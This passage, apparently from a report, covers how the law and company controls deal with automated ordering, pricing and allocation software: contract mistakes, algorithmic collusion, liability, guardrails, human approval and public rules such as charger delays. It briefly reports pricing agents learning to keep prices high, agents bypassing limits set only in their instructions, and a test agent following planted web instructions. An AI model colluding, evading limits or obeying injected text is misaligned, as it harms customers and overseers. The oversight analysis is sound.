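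B2C2's programmer had foreseen that the market might be nearly empty at some point, and had set the program to quote an extreme price when that happened. The program offered ether, a cryptocurrency, at about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. The platform accepted on behalf of the indebted customers, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth around 12 bitcoin at the usual rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

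Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the majority of the judges looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected anyone to accept such a price by mistake, and had not written the program to exploit such a mistake. Quoine lost on the contract claim, but won on a separate claim about whether it held the bitcoin on trust.

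Lord Mance, the only judge to dissent, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a serious error. His approach resembles article 8's second condition, which depends on what the other party should have known. Even so, Quoine might have lost under article 8, because the parties can agree to different rules and Quoine had promised in its terms that trades were final.

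The majority's method would be harder to apply to the wholesaler's agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and one man had chosen the ten-bitcoin price, whereas nobody chose to order 5,000 cases. A court could look at what the person who wrote the agent's instructions knew, but it could not tell from "keep the stores well stocked at reasonable cost" what that person thought of such an order.

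### Different rules in different countries

It is too early to say how widely states will adopt the Model Law. The overview table that UNCITRAL (2026) updated in September has no column for it, so it does not show how many states have enacted it. Mondaq's *Thailand Set To Overhaul Its E-Transactions Framework* describes a draft Thai law, open for public comment in May and June 2026, with a rule close to article 8. The Commonwealth adopted a model law in September 2025 to help its members enact UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Canada, a Commonwealth member, has enacted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996.

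Parliament of Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) protects contracts made between automated systems but adds no rules like articles 7 and 8. It also covers typing errors. A clerk who enters 5,000 instead of 500 on a supplier's website may withdraw the error if the site gave no chance to correct it, provided the clerk reports it as soon as possible and the buyer has not benefited from the goods. A company whose software agent orders 5,000 instead of 500 has no such right under the new sections and must rely on the general law.

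These differences matter most when an order crosses a border. In *From Code to Consent*, Kern argues that if a buyer's AI orders parts from a seller abroad whose own law does not recognise declarations by autonomous systems, the seller can always deny that a contract exists. "Always" is too strong for the European Union, where the Rome I Regulation allows this defence only if it would be unreasonable to judge the seller's conduct by the law that governs the contract. Some countries, including Argentina and Chile, also still require international sales contracts to be in writing, and Kern concludes that an AI cannot meet this requirement.

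Most of these legal systems hold the person or business using the software responsible for what it does. Kern reports that the prevailing opinion in Germany treats AI as its user's tool. The United Arab Emirates gives "modern technological means" legal capacity, but still makes the business owner liable for what they do. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) endorses the view of Deborah DeMott, a leading American scholar of agency law, that the word "agent" has misled people. In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument and "not the common law agent" of its developer or its user.

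PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, has proposed a new type of corporate entity for AI agents. This would give a supplier a clear party to sue. But if the entity held £5,000 and owed £100,000, it would matter to the supplier whether the people who set it up had to pay the rest.

Companies can also write their own rules, since articles 7 and 8 both defer to what the parties agree. The wholesaler and supplier could agree, for example, that an order above 1,000 cases is not binding until a person confirms it. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model rules, published a set for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers, but these would not help two businesses. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol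 for Agentic Commerce* (2026) announces an open standard that lets AI agents find a deal's terms, the law that governs it and the way to resolve a dispute. Such a standard makes the terms easier to find and prove, but people still have to decide which safeguards to include, such as the 1,000-case limit.

### Competition law when nobody agreed

Competition cases are often difficult because, unlike in a contract dispute, there is no agreement to argue about. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law similarly requires an agreement or other coordination between firms. Two petrol stations that each watch the other's prices and decide not to undercut them break neither rule. Courts accept this because they could hardly order a company to ignore a price its rival displays beside the road.

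Investigators of ordinary cartels look for meetings and emails, but there may be none to find if two pricing programs have learned to avoid price wars. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, agents left notes for themselves. Such notes might show that the agents were aiming to keep prices high, but that would not amount to an agreement, and the managers of both firms may never have read the notes.

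Collusion is easier to prove if competitors share a software supplier. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system that had sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

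Using the same pricing software does not by itself make competing companies liable for restraining competition. In August 2025, an American appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed pricing software from the same company. The guests who sued did not argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court held that the separate licences did not restrain competition between the hotels.

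RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, went further by pooling landlords' data. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used private lease information supplied by competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025, the two sides proposed a settlement in which RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data when its software calculates a rent, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that had discouraged rent cuts, and to accept a monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

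These terms fit a scheme in which private data flows through one company. They would do little about programs that learn from public prices, such as the rents on a listings website.

California tried to make such cases easier to bring with AB 325, a law in force since January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, including public data, to influence a price or another commercial term. The law forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the terms it recommends. "Commercial terms" include availability and output, so the law could also apply to a program that rival suppliers shared to decide how much to deliver to a town.

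AB 325's more important change may be procedural. American courts often dismiss competition claims at the start because the alleged facts are equally consistent with companies acting independently. Under AB 325, a person who sues under California's competition law only has to show that a conspiracy is plausible, without alleging facts that tend to exclude independent action. More claimants should therefore get to see the companies' records, but they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. If two companies separately give the same language model the same instruction to maximise profit, and each agent learns to keep its prices high, a claimant may lose even after finding out exactly how it happened.

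### Product liability and the losses it leaves out

A person harmed by software may have no claim based on a contract or a cartel. Product liability law lets some of these people claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

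The directive helps claimants when records are missing or the technology is complex. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can remain liable for defects that arise after sale if they still control the product, for example through updates.

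But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of loss. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Lost profits alone do not qualify, nor does discrimination. The factory that stopped when two wholesalers ordered too much could not use the directive to recover its £100,000. A shopper in the remote town who had to drive thirty miles for groceries could not use it either, nor could an Amazon Prime member whose neighbourhood had no same-day delivery.

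The outcome is harder to predict if replenishment software sends a town's insulin to a more profitable region and a patient in the town becomes seriously ill. The directive covers this injury in principle, but the patient would have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The software's maker would reply that the program did what it was designed to do and that the pharmacy chain chose the objective. A court might accept that a program for distributing medicine should have been designed to maintain a minimum local supply, but this is far from certain.

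For other losses, victims usually have to prove negligence under national law, and many countries restrict claims for purely financial harm. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1972, contractors carelessly cut a power cable and a steelworks had to stop. The court let the owner recover the value of the damaged metal in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on four further batches that it could not melt while the power was off. The factory in the wholesalers' example ran out of parts but none of its property was damaged, so an English court would probably award it nothing in negligence. French law is more generous about such losses.

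The European Commission also planned to make negligence claims easier to prove. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, from September 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The presumption would have helped someone who could show that a company had broken a duty but not how the breach affected the software. It would not have created new duties, so the stopped factory would have been no better off in a country that does not compensate such losses. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

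### How vendor contracts pass the loss to the user

The wholesaler that has to pay for 5,000 cases will probably try to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. The Model Law does not cover that claim, because it deals only with the parties to the order. What the wholesaler can recover therefore depends mainly on its contract with that company.

Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the wholesaler pays £1,000 a month for its agent and loses £45,000 by selling the 4,500 unwanted cases at half of what they cost. Even if it proves that the vendor broke the contract, it recovers at most £12,000 and bears the other £33,000 itself. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and indirect losses, so the wholesaler might recover nothing for other sales it lost because the extra stock filled its warehouse. Since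 vendors rarely promise that an AI agent's output will be correct, the wholesaler may also struggle to prove a breach.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that charges £12,000 a year cannot insure every customer against any loss, and it doesn't know whether a customer will use the agent to buy beer or aircraft engines. The customer knows what it is buying and can set a spending limit. The argument is weaker for setting the cap at a year's fees, which have little to do with the harm a mistake could cause or with what the vendor's insurance covers.

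English courts can reject a cap on liability in a company's standard terms if it is unreasonable. St Albans council won such a case against International Computers Limited (ICL), which had sold it software to help administer a local tax. An error in the software overstated the number of people who would pay, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000, though the company had insurance for £50 million. The High Court held that the limit was unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 1996 but reduced the damages. A large company that negotiated its terms would find it harder to get a cap rejected.

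A vendor cannot use such a cap against an injured person who claims under the new EU directive, because the directive forbids contracts that exclude or limit its protection. The caps matter mostly between businesses, which have no claim under the directive. Some contracts also require the customer to review the agent's output before relying on it. If the wholesaler bought the agent to avoid checking each order, that clause will be hard to follow, but the vendor can still cite it after the 5,000 cases arrive.

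## What companies can do before and during use

A limit on order size would have helped the wholesaler with 4,500 unwanted cases more than a claim against its software vendor. Such limits are easy to program but harder to choose, because every control has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong, and none catches every problem.

### Minimum supplies

The company that supplies City A and Town B could have guaranteed A 60 units at a cost of £2 in profit. To set such a guarantee before launch, managers have to decide the least A may receive. They can run the software with several minimums to see what each would cost.

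If a late lorry leaves the company with only 50 units, no plan can give A its minimum of 60, and a solver that must satisfy every constraint returns no plan at all. The company can instead use a *soft constraint*, which lets the software break the minimum but subtracts a penalty from the objective for each missing unit. When a unit earns 10p more in B than in A, a 5p penalty is too small to stop the software moving units to B, but a 50p penalty keeps A at 60. If B's profit per unit then rises to £8.00, each unit moved gains £3.00, so the software cuts A to 40 again despite the penalty. A fixed minimum is safer if it comes with a rule for shortages, such as cutting every place's minimum by the same percentage.

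A minimum can also shrink unnoticed. If the company promises A 75% of A's forecast demand and bases the forecast on past sales, a shortage lowers both the forecast and the promised amount. A fixed quantity avoids this, but sends unwanted goods if A's customers move away. Both kinds of minimum protect only the groups the company lists, so Amazon could have met a minimum for Boston as a whole while leaving out Roxbury.

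The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends building limits on AI agents into the surrounding system. An agent may bypass a limit that exists only in its instructions, or stop applying it. The program that sends out the orders should therefore reject any plan that gives A fewer than 60 units, whatever reasons the agent gives.

### Simulations and trial runs

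A simulation can mislead if it assumes that everyone else will keep behaving as before. Suppose a supplier has 100 cases, two retailers need 60 each, and the supplier rations in proportion to orders. If both order 60, each gets 50. One retailer tests new software on last year's records, in which its rival always ordered 60. In the test, the software orders 90 and the retailer gets the full 60 cases, so the software appears to work. But if the rival buys similar software and also orders 90, each gets 50 again, and the supplier receives orders for 180 cases when the retailers need only 120.

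IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as one at a time, but warns that joint testing is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. The retailer cannot inspect its rival's software, but it can assume different reactions, such as the rival copying it or overreacting, and look for plans that work reasonably well in every case. It will still miss any reaction that nobody thought of.

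Finding rare mistakes in simulation takes many runs. If an agent places no extreme orders in 30 simulated runs, the true rate could still be nearly 10% of runs. After 300 clean runs, it could be about 1%. Each run uses computing time, and someone has to build a believable model of the suppliers and customers.

The company can then run the new software beside the old process without acting on its output. In the example of City A and Town B, the old process would send City A 80 units while the new software would propose 40, and managers would see the difference before it affected any customers. The trial also reveals faulty stock records and wrong lead times. However, the company pays to run both processes for a few months and waits longer for any savings.

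However, a trial run cannot reveal a feedback loop, because the new software's decisions don't affect anything yet. Suppose a clerk stocks 120 loaves a day at the bread shop while the new software makes forecasts that nobody uses. The shop never sells out, so its sales match demand, and the forecast looks accurate, moving between about 93 and 107. Once the software sets the stock, the forecast falls towards 80 as before.

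A gradual launch can catch some of these problems. According to IMDA, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave AI coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without access to outside tools. A grocery chain could start with four of its forty stores. But four stores take little from a shared warehouse, so the chain might not see how the software handles a serious shortage until most stores use it.

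### Limits on orders and on change

A *guardrail* is a fixed limit on what a system may do, enforced outside the system's own reasoning. If a wholesaler usually buys 500 cases a week, a cap of 1,000 cases would block an order for 5,000. The cap should apply to the week's total, because an agent could otherwise place five orders of 1,000. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, says in IMDA's framework that it sets a limit on the total bank transfer before its payroll agent starts each month's run.

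A cap that stops any order from exceeding the previous week's by more than 20% would block the 5,000-case order, but an agent that raises its order by 20% every week would still reach that size in thirteen weeks. The cap also slows the response to real demand. If customers suddenly want 1,000 cases a week instead of 500, the wholesaler can order only 600, then 720, then 864, and falls 816 cases short before it catches up. Spending caps lowered most models' costs in the Beer Game, but the researchers set them knowing the total demand.

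Companies can limit falls as well as rises. If A's weekly supply could drop by no more than 10% at a time, it would take seven weeks to fall from 80 units to 40. The delay would cost the company about £10 in profit. It would not stop the fall, but it would give somebody time to notice and object.

### Why forty approvals are not one approval

A cap is not enough for some actions. IMDA suggests requiring human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Dayos, a company in IMDA's framework, sorts internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff can undo it, and whether human review is practical. Its agent handles the easiest 60% alone, subject to regular audits. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%.

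Approval thresholds catch large, sudden actions but can miss a large result that builds up from small ones. Suppose the software moves 40 units out of City A one at a time, and a planner reviews each transfer. Every transfer adds 10p of profit, and none reduces A's supply by more than 2.5%. The planner could reasonably approve all forty, yet refuse a single proposal to move all 40 units, which would halve A's supply.

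The two decisions differ because each request compares A's supply with its level a moment earlier. The harm may also grow faster than the number of missing units, since the first might be one of several similar brands of bread and the fortieth might be the last loaf. If several planners share the work, each may see less than half of the transfers.

The remedy is to include the total in each request, such as how many units A has lost since a fixed date. The company could also require a senior manager to approve any plan that takes A below 70. These checks take managers' time and work only for totals the company has decided to count.

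Some systems interrupt users with fewer requests by making approvals last. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, approving a type of command can permanently allow it for that project, although the system asks again if a later version looks suspicious. One approval then covers many actions that the user never sees.

### How well people correct ordering software

Approval helps only if reviewers make good decisions. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, which examined 20,787 decisions about packaged meat and ready meals in three stores of an upmarket European supermarket chain. In each store, one employee per product group could accept or change the software's proposed orders.

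When a product had sold out in the previous week, employees became more likely to order less than the software proposed, even though the obvious response is to order at least that much. After allowing for other influences, the researchers estimated that a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 8.6%.

Their explanation is *censorship bias*: people treat sales as demand, as the bread shop did. Software that has allowed for lost sales proposes a larger order, but an employee who sees only the low sales figure may think the order is too large and cut it. This brings back the error that the software had corrected.

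After an employee cut an order, the estimated chance of a new stockout was 37% if the product had recently sold out and 15% if it had not. The researchers allowed for the fact that some products sell out repeatedly, but they could not observe what each employee was thinking.

They then used data from two more stores to estimate what would have happened if the software had blocked certain cuts. Employees there had made 842 cuts, and 154 of them led to stockouts.

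| Cuts blocked | Number | Of those, followed by a stockout | Change in profit | Change in holding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The average profit on a unit was about four times its holding cost, so the last rule gains roughly £4 for every £1 it costs. Blocking small cuts would have prevented the most harmful decisions but lost money, because most small cuts saved stock without emptying a shelf. Overall, fewer than 20% of employees' cuts led to a stockout. The figures are estimates, since no store tried the rules, and some of the shelves might have emptied later anyway. The researchers suggest that a warning might work as well as a block, but they did not test one.

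Other studies also find that staff often depart from the software's advice. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 combinations of product and store, and found that managers consistently changed the system's orders. The researchers note that managers' incentives may differ from the software's objective, or that managers may think the software performs badly. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk about a field experiment, describes managers who delayed ordering when the software recommended it and rushed to order when it did not.

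The effect of overriding the software varies by setting. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* reviews earlier research which found that overrides lowered revenue in fashion pricing and profit in the car industry, while salespeople's changes to car-loan prices raised profit. Local staff sometimes have information that the software lacks, such as roadworks outside the shop.

None of this measures how often reviewers stop a bad recommendation, which is what a company needs to know. The supermarket study examines the changes people made, but does not show how many of the proposals they accepted were wrong. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides and fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. But few overrides may also mean that the agent is good, and the supermarket study shows that frequent overrides need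 not mean good judgement. A company could test reviewers more directly by adding deliberately bad proposals to the queue, with a block on carrying them out, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### Watching who receives what

When the haulage rate changed, profit rose from £498 to £506, but City A's supply halved. An alarm on falling profit would not have gone off, so the company needs a separate alarm on how much each place receives.

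The company should track quantities as well as shares. Either measure would have worked in this case, because A's share fell from 80% to 40%. But if the company's total stock fell from 100 units to 50, A could keep its 80% share and still lose half its supply.

The comparison date also matters. Suppose A loses 2% of its supply every week, and an alarm sounds only if supply falls by 5% from one week to the next. The alarm will never sound, even though A's supply halves in 35 weeks. An alarm that compares each week with a fixed starting level, and sounds at a 10% fall, goes off in the sixth week. Managers then have to update the starting level when demand really changes, and each time they may accept a loss without discussing it.

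More detailed monitoring finds more problems but also produces more false alarms. If a chain has forty stores, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, it will get about 21 false alarms a year. If it tracks 2,000 products in every store at the same rate, it will get more than 40,000. A company can reduce false alarms by checking totals for each place every week and tracking individual products only for essentials such as bread or medicine.

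The categories should include characteristics that the software does not use. For example, Amazon could have compared its map of same-day delivery areas with census data on race before launch, without adding that data to the software.

### A way to carry on without the system

An operator can switch off a misbehaving system only if something else can take over. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that food companies are losing the ability to do this. Databases and automated approvals now determine whether a shipment can move, so food that a system cannot confirm may sit in a warehouse while shops run short. Companies drop manual procedures to save money and stop training staff to use them.

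His main examples are the 2021 ransomware attack on the meat company JBS, which halted plants even though the animals, staff and buildings were there, and more recent cyberattacks that delayed deliveries to American grocers. He adds that some Australian farmers managed to override the systems. He does not say how much food was stranded, or which incidents support his claim that manual intervention becomes necessary after about 72 hours. These were attacks, not unplanned results of optimisation, but they are still relevant because a company that turns off its replenishment software after an alarm faces much the same problem as one whose software an attacker has disabled.

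If a retail chain has to switch off its allocation software, a realistic manual fallback is to repeat a recent set of deliveries and let store managers phone in urgent changes. Staff could not set every quantity by hand. A chain with forty stores and 2,000 products sets 80,000 quantities a night, and a clerk who spent five seconds on each would need more than 100 hours. If the chain is switching off the software because it undersupplied a town, the chain should repeat deliveries from before the shift. Staff need regular practice, and deliveries will be less efficient on practice days.

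The company also has to choose what the system does by default when nobody can approve an action. IMDA recommends that the system refuse it. That makes sense for a large payment, but in Alzuhair's account, refusal strands the food. For routine deliveries, continuing with the last approved plan would be safer.

### Which advice has evidence behind it

Singapore's framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The current version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Its case studies mostly describe controls without measuring how many mistakes they prevented. Dayos, for example, reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs, but gives no error rate for its three tiers.

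The recommendation to test agents before launch has more support, because some tests found problems. In trials by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. In another trial, an agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses after reading instructions planted by a simulated attacker. These results do not show how many problems remain.

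Trumpler and colleagues offer a way to measure how independently an agent works. Suppose an agent carries out N tasks, of which it creates N_I itself and consults someone about N_C. Its autonomy score is

w₁ × (N_I/N) + w₂ × (1 − N_C/N),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. An agent that creates 12 of its 20 tasks and consults someone about five scores 0.675 with equal weights. A company could set a permitted range for each kind of work and investigate if the score drifts outside it.

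Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 simulated runs of a ten-week Beer Game. In each run, they varied the instructions given to one company's agent, which ranged from asking the user about everything to working alone. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the wholesaler and the factory were not statistically significant. They suggest that companies near the customer may need closer human oversight.

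The experiment cannot support that advice, because no human took part. A simple function stood in for the user and approved every request. The retailer's agent also performed badly throughout, meeting only 29% of demand on average, so its results may be weak evidence of how a competent system would behave.

The score has the same limitation in practice. It measures how often an agent asks for approval but not what the reviewer does with the request, so it can be the same whether a planner checks every figure or approves everything unread. A company that adopted the score would also need to record how often reviewers refused requests and how often those refusals were right.

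## Public rules aimed at unplanned effects

A company can limit what its own software orders, but stopping a million devices in other people's homes from switching on at the same moment takes a government rule that requires the same precaution from everyone. Britain has set such rules for car chargers, China for delivery deadlines and the United States for share trading.

### A random delay for car chargers

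Many British electricity tariffs are cheaper overnight, and smart chargers wait for the cheap period to begin. If it begins at half past midnight, thousands of chargers may start in the same second, although no driver or supplier wanted them to. NESO, which balances supply and demand on Britain's grid, cites forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. If 2% of typical 7-kilowatt home chargers switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. NESO considers such a jump much more severe than the loss of supply that caused widespread power cuts in August 2019.

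*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, in case the limit has to rise later. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply when the charger is providing certain services that help to balance the grid. Whoever sells the charger must ensure that it complies. The rule covers most private chargers sold for homes and workplaces in Great Britain since June 2022.

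Suppose 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each are set to start at half past midnight.

| Longest delay | How demand rises | Demand once all have started |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 megawatts at once | 700 megawatts |
| 600 seconds | About 70 megawatts a minute | 700 megawatts |
| 1,800 seconds | About 23 megawatts a minute | 700 megawatts |

With the ten-minute delay, about 167 chargers start each second. Each charger's delay is set separately at random, so demand rises very smoothly. About 10,000 chargers start in any one minute, and chance rarely changes that number by more than 200. Power stations can follow this rise much more easily than a sudden jump.

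But the last column doesn't change, because the first car to start charges for three hours and is still charging when the last car starts. The delay slows the rise in demand without lowering the peak. NESO warns that even with random delays, demand that follows prices could climb by several gigawatts very quickly.

This matters most on local networks. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected charging data from 96 homes and used it to simulate two neighbourhoods. Once 30% of homes had an electric car, charging created a night-time peak as high as the usual evening one, and more cars made it higher. At worst, the night peak was 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network.

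A rough calculation shows why the threshold might be near 30%. Suppose 100 homes together use 100 kilowatts at the evening peak and 30 kilowatts overnight, and 30 of the homes have an electric car. Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* reports that owners typically charge at home two to three times a week, so about 11 cars charge on a given night. At 7 kilowatts each, they add 77 kilowatts, which takes the overnight total to 107, above the evening peak. A ten-minute delay does not change this total, because all 11 cars are charging by 12:40 a.m.

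Another part of the same regulations may make the problem worse. Most chargers must come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8am to 11am and 4pm to 10pm. National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022) lists such built-in cheap periods among the possible causes of chargers acting together. One rule therefore encourages drivers to charge at the same times, and another spreads out the moment they start. (The report's author, Sygensys, is a start-up that develops technology for this problem, so it has an interest in stressing it.)

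### Has the delay worked?

The published evidence mostly covers whether chargers have the feature. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) found that manufacturers' websites listed all the required non-security features for 28% of models released in the second half of 2022. By early 2023, they did so for 94% of new and updated models. The evaluators did not test the chargers. The government expected an interim study of the rule's effects by 2025 and a final one by 2027.

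The evaluation also found that customers knew little about smart charging and tended to ignore the features rather than override them. This is disappointing for most purposes, but it helps the random delay, which works best when customers don't override it.

The side effects for drivers are small. A driver who needs the whole cheap period might have to buy ten minutes' worth of electricity, about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, at the higher rate. If that rate is 20p more per kilowatt-hour, the extra cost is about 23p.

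Manufacturers had a harder time, although their complaints concern the regulations as a whole. About three-quarters of the industry representatives interviewed found it difficult or very difficult to comply, and some said that a delay designed for homes may not suit workplaces. The Department for Transport nevertheless told Parliament in its *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 Regulatory Report* (2025) that industry had broadly responded positively to the regulations. The UK Government's *Electric vehicle smart charging process evaluation*, a review of the charger market, found that prices of single-phase chargers rose by about 7.8% as the rules came in, and those of three-phase chargers by 35%. A global chip shortage and general inflation probably caused part of the increase.

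The UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposes a random delay of up to ten minutes for electric heating and home batteries too, wherever there is a risk of herding. These requirements would apply from the end of 2027. BEAMA (2026), a manufacturers' association, replied that the wider package of rules could not be implemented in its current form.

Even the network companies doubt that the delay will be enough. The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* calls for another solution as charging demand grows, and suggests electricity prices that change every half-hour. But National Grid ESO's report attributes sudden jumps in demand to half-hourly prices. Such prices would help only if cheap periods differed between homes, because chargers with the same cheapest half-hour will still all run then.

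Samende and colleagues propose paying the companies that control chargers to spread out their customers' charging. The local network operator would give each company a capacity limit and reward it for keeping demand between 40% and 70% of that limit. Unlike the delay, this scheme targets the height of the peak, but they report no results from trying it.

### Delivery deadlines in China

China's rule targets a feedback loop suspected on food-delivery platforms, in which riders hurry to meet a deadline and the software learns from their faster trips. In guidance issued in July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. They also told platforms to set targets for order numbers and punctuality by "taking the middle", and to relax delivery deadlines where appropriate.

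Such guidance is weaker than a law, but binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. The rules require companies that coordinate work through algorithms to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve how the algorithms handle order distribution, working hours, rewards and penalties. They don't set a formula for deadlines.

In an invented example, five riders take 28, 31, 34, 38 and 44 minutes over the same trip. A platform that used the fastest time would set a deadline of 28 minutes, while one "taking the middle" would set it at 34. If the two slowest riders then speed up just enough to arrive in 34 minutes, the middle time is still 34, so the deadline doesn't get shorter.

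But riders who fear a fine will probably leave themselves a margin. Suppose everyone who isn't already at least two minutes early speeds up to arrive two minutes before the deadline. The times become 28, 31, 32, 32 and 32, so the next deadline is 32 minutes. The one after that is 30, and the third is 28, which was the fastest rider's original time. Using the middle time to set the deadline therefore slows the loop but may not stop it.

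Some evidence suggests that the guidance changed what platforms did. Within two months, Meituan had explained publicly that it used the longest of four time estimates. However, the company was already under public pressure, and it kept fining riders for late deliveries for years before promising to stop by the end of 2025. Outsiders would need comparable records of deadlines and accidents from before and after the guidance to judge whether riders became safer, and the platforms hold most of that data.

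The main side effect is longer promised delivery times. If only one platform allowed more time, it could lose customers to a faster rival. This is a good argument for a public rule, because if every platform has to relax its deadlines, none loses customers to the others by doing so.

### Trading pauses after the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

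Fast-trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute was to sell 900. If volume rose to 50,000, the target rose to 4,500, even if most of the trading was the same contracts passing back and forth.

The fall spread from futures to shares. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) reports that the main share indices dropped by about 9% and recovered almost completely within 36 minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The paper attributes the crash partly to a small trader who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. The official American report, published in 2010, put more weight on the selling program. The causes are still disputed, but nobody involved intended a crash of that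 size.

The futures exchange's own safeguard paused trading for five seconds that afternoon, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. American share markets already had rules for a general pause, but the first threshold was a 10% fall, which the crash never reached. Since 2013, all US share trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. The first two pauses do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

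Individual shares also have price bands. For most large companies, trades must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Exchanges and other trading venues have to enforce these limits, which inconvenience investors when they can't trade.

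The bands make one-cent trades in a $40 share almost impossible, but they limit only how fast a price can fall. A share that lost 4% every five minutes could stay within its band and still lose 39% in an hour.

It is less clear that pauses curb panic selling. The general pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market did not go on to reach the 13% threshold on any of them. That is encouraging, but nobody knows what would have happened without the pauses.

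Trading pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 American shares and exchange-traded funds. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, so traders struggled to value it while some of those shares were paused.

In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause in stock trading after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. With the thresholds so close together, investors had good reason to sell before the market shut. The American thresholds of 7% and 13% leave more room for trading to settle.

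### What the EU AI Act means for ordinary stock allocation

Each of these rules targets a known effect, whereas the EU AI Act regulates AI systems in general. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems must, among other things, monitor how they work.

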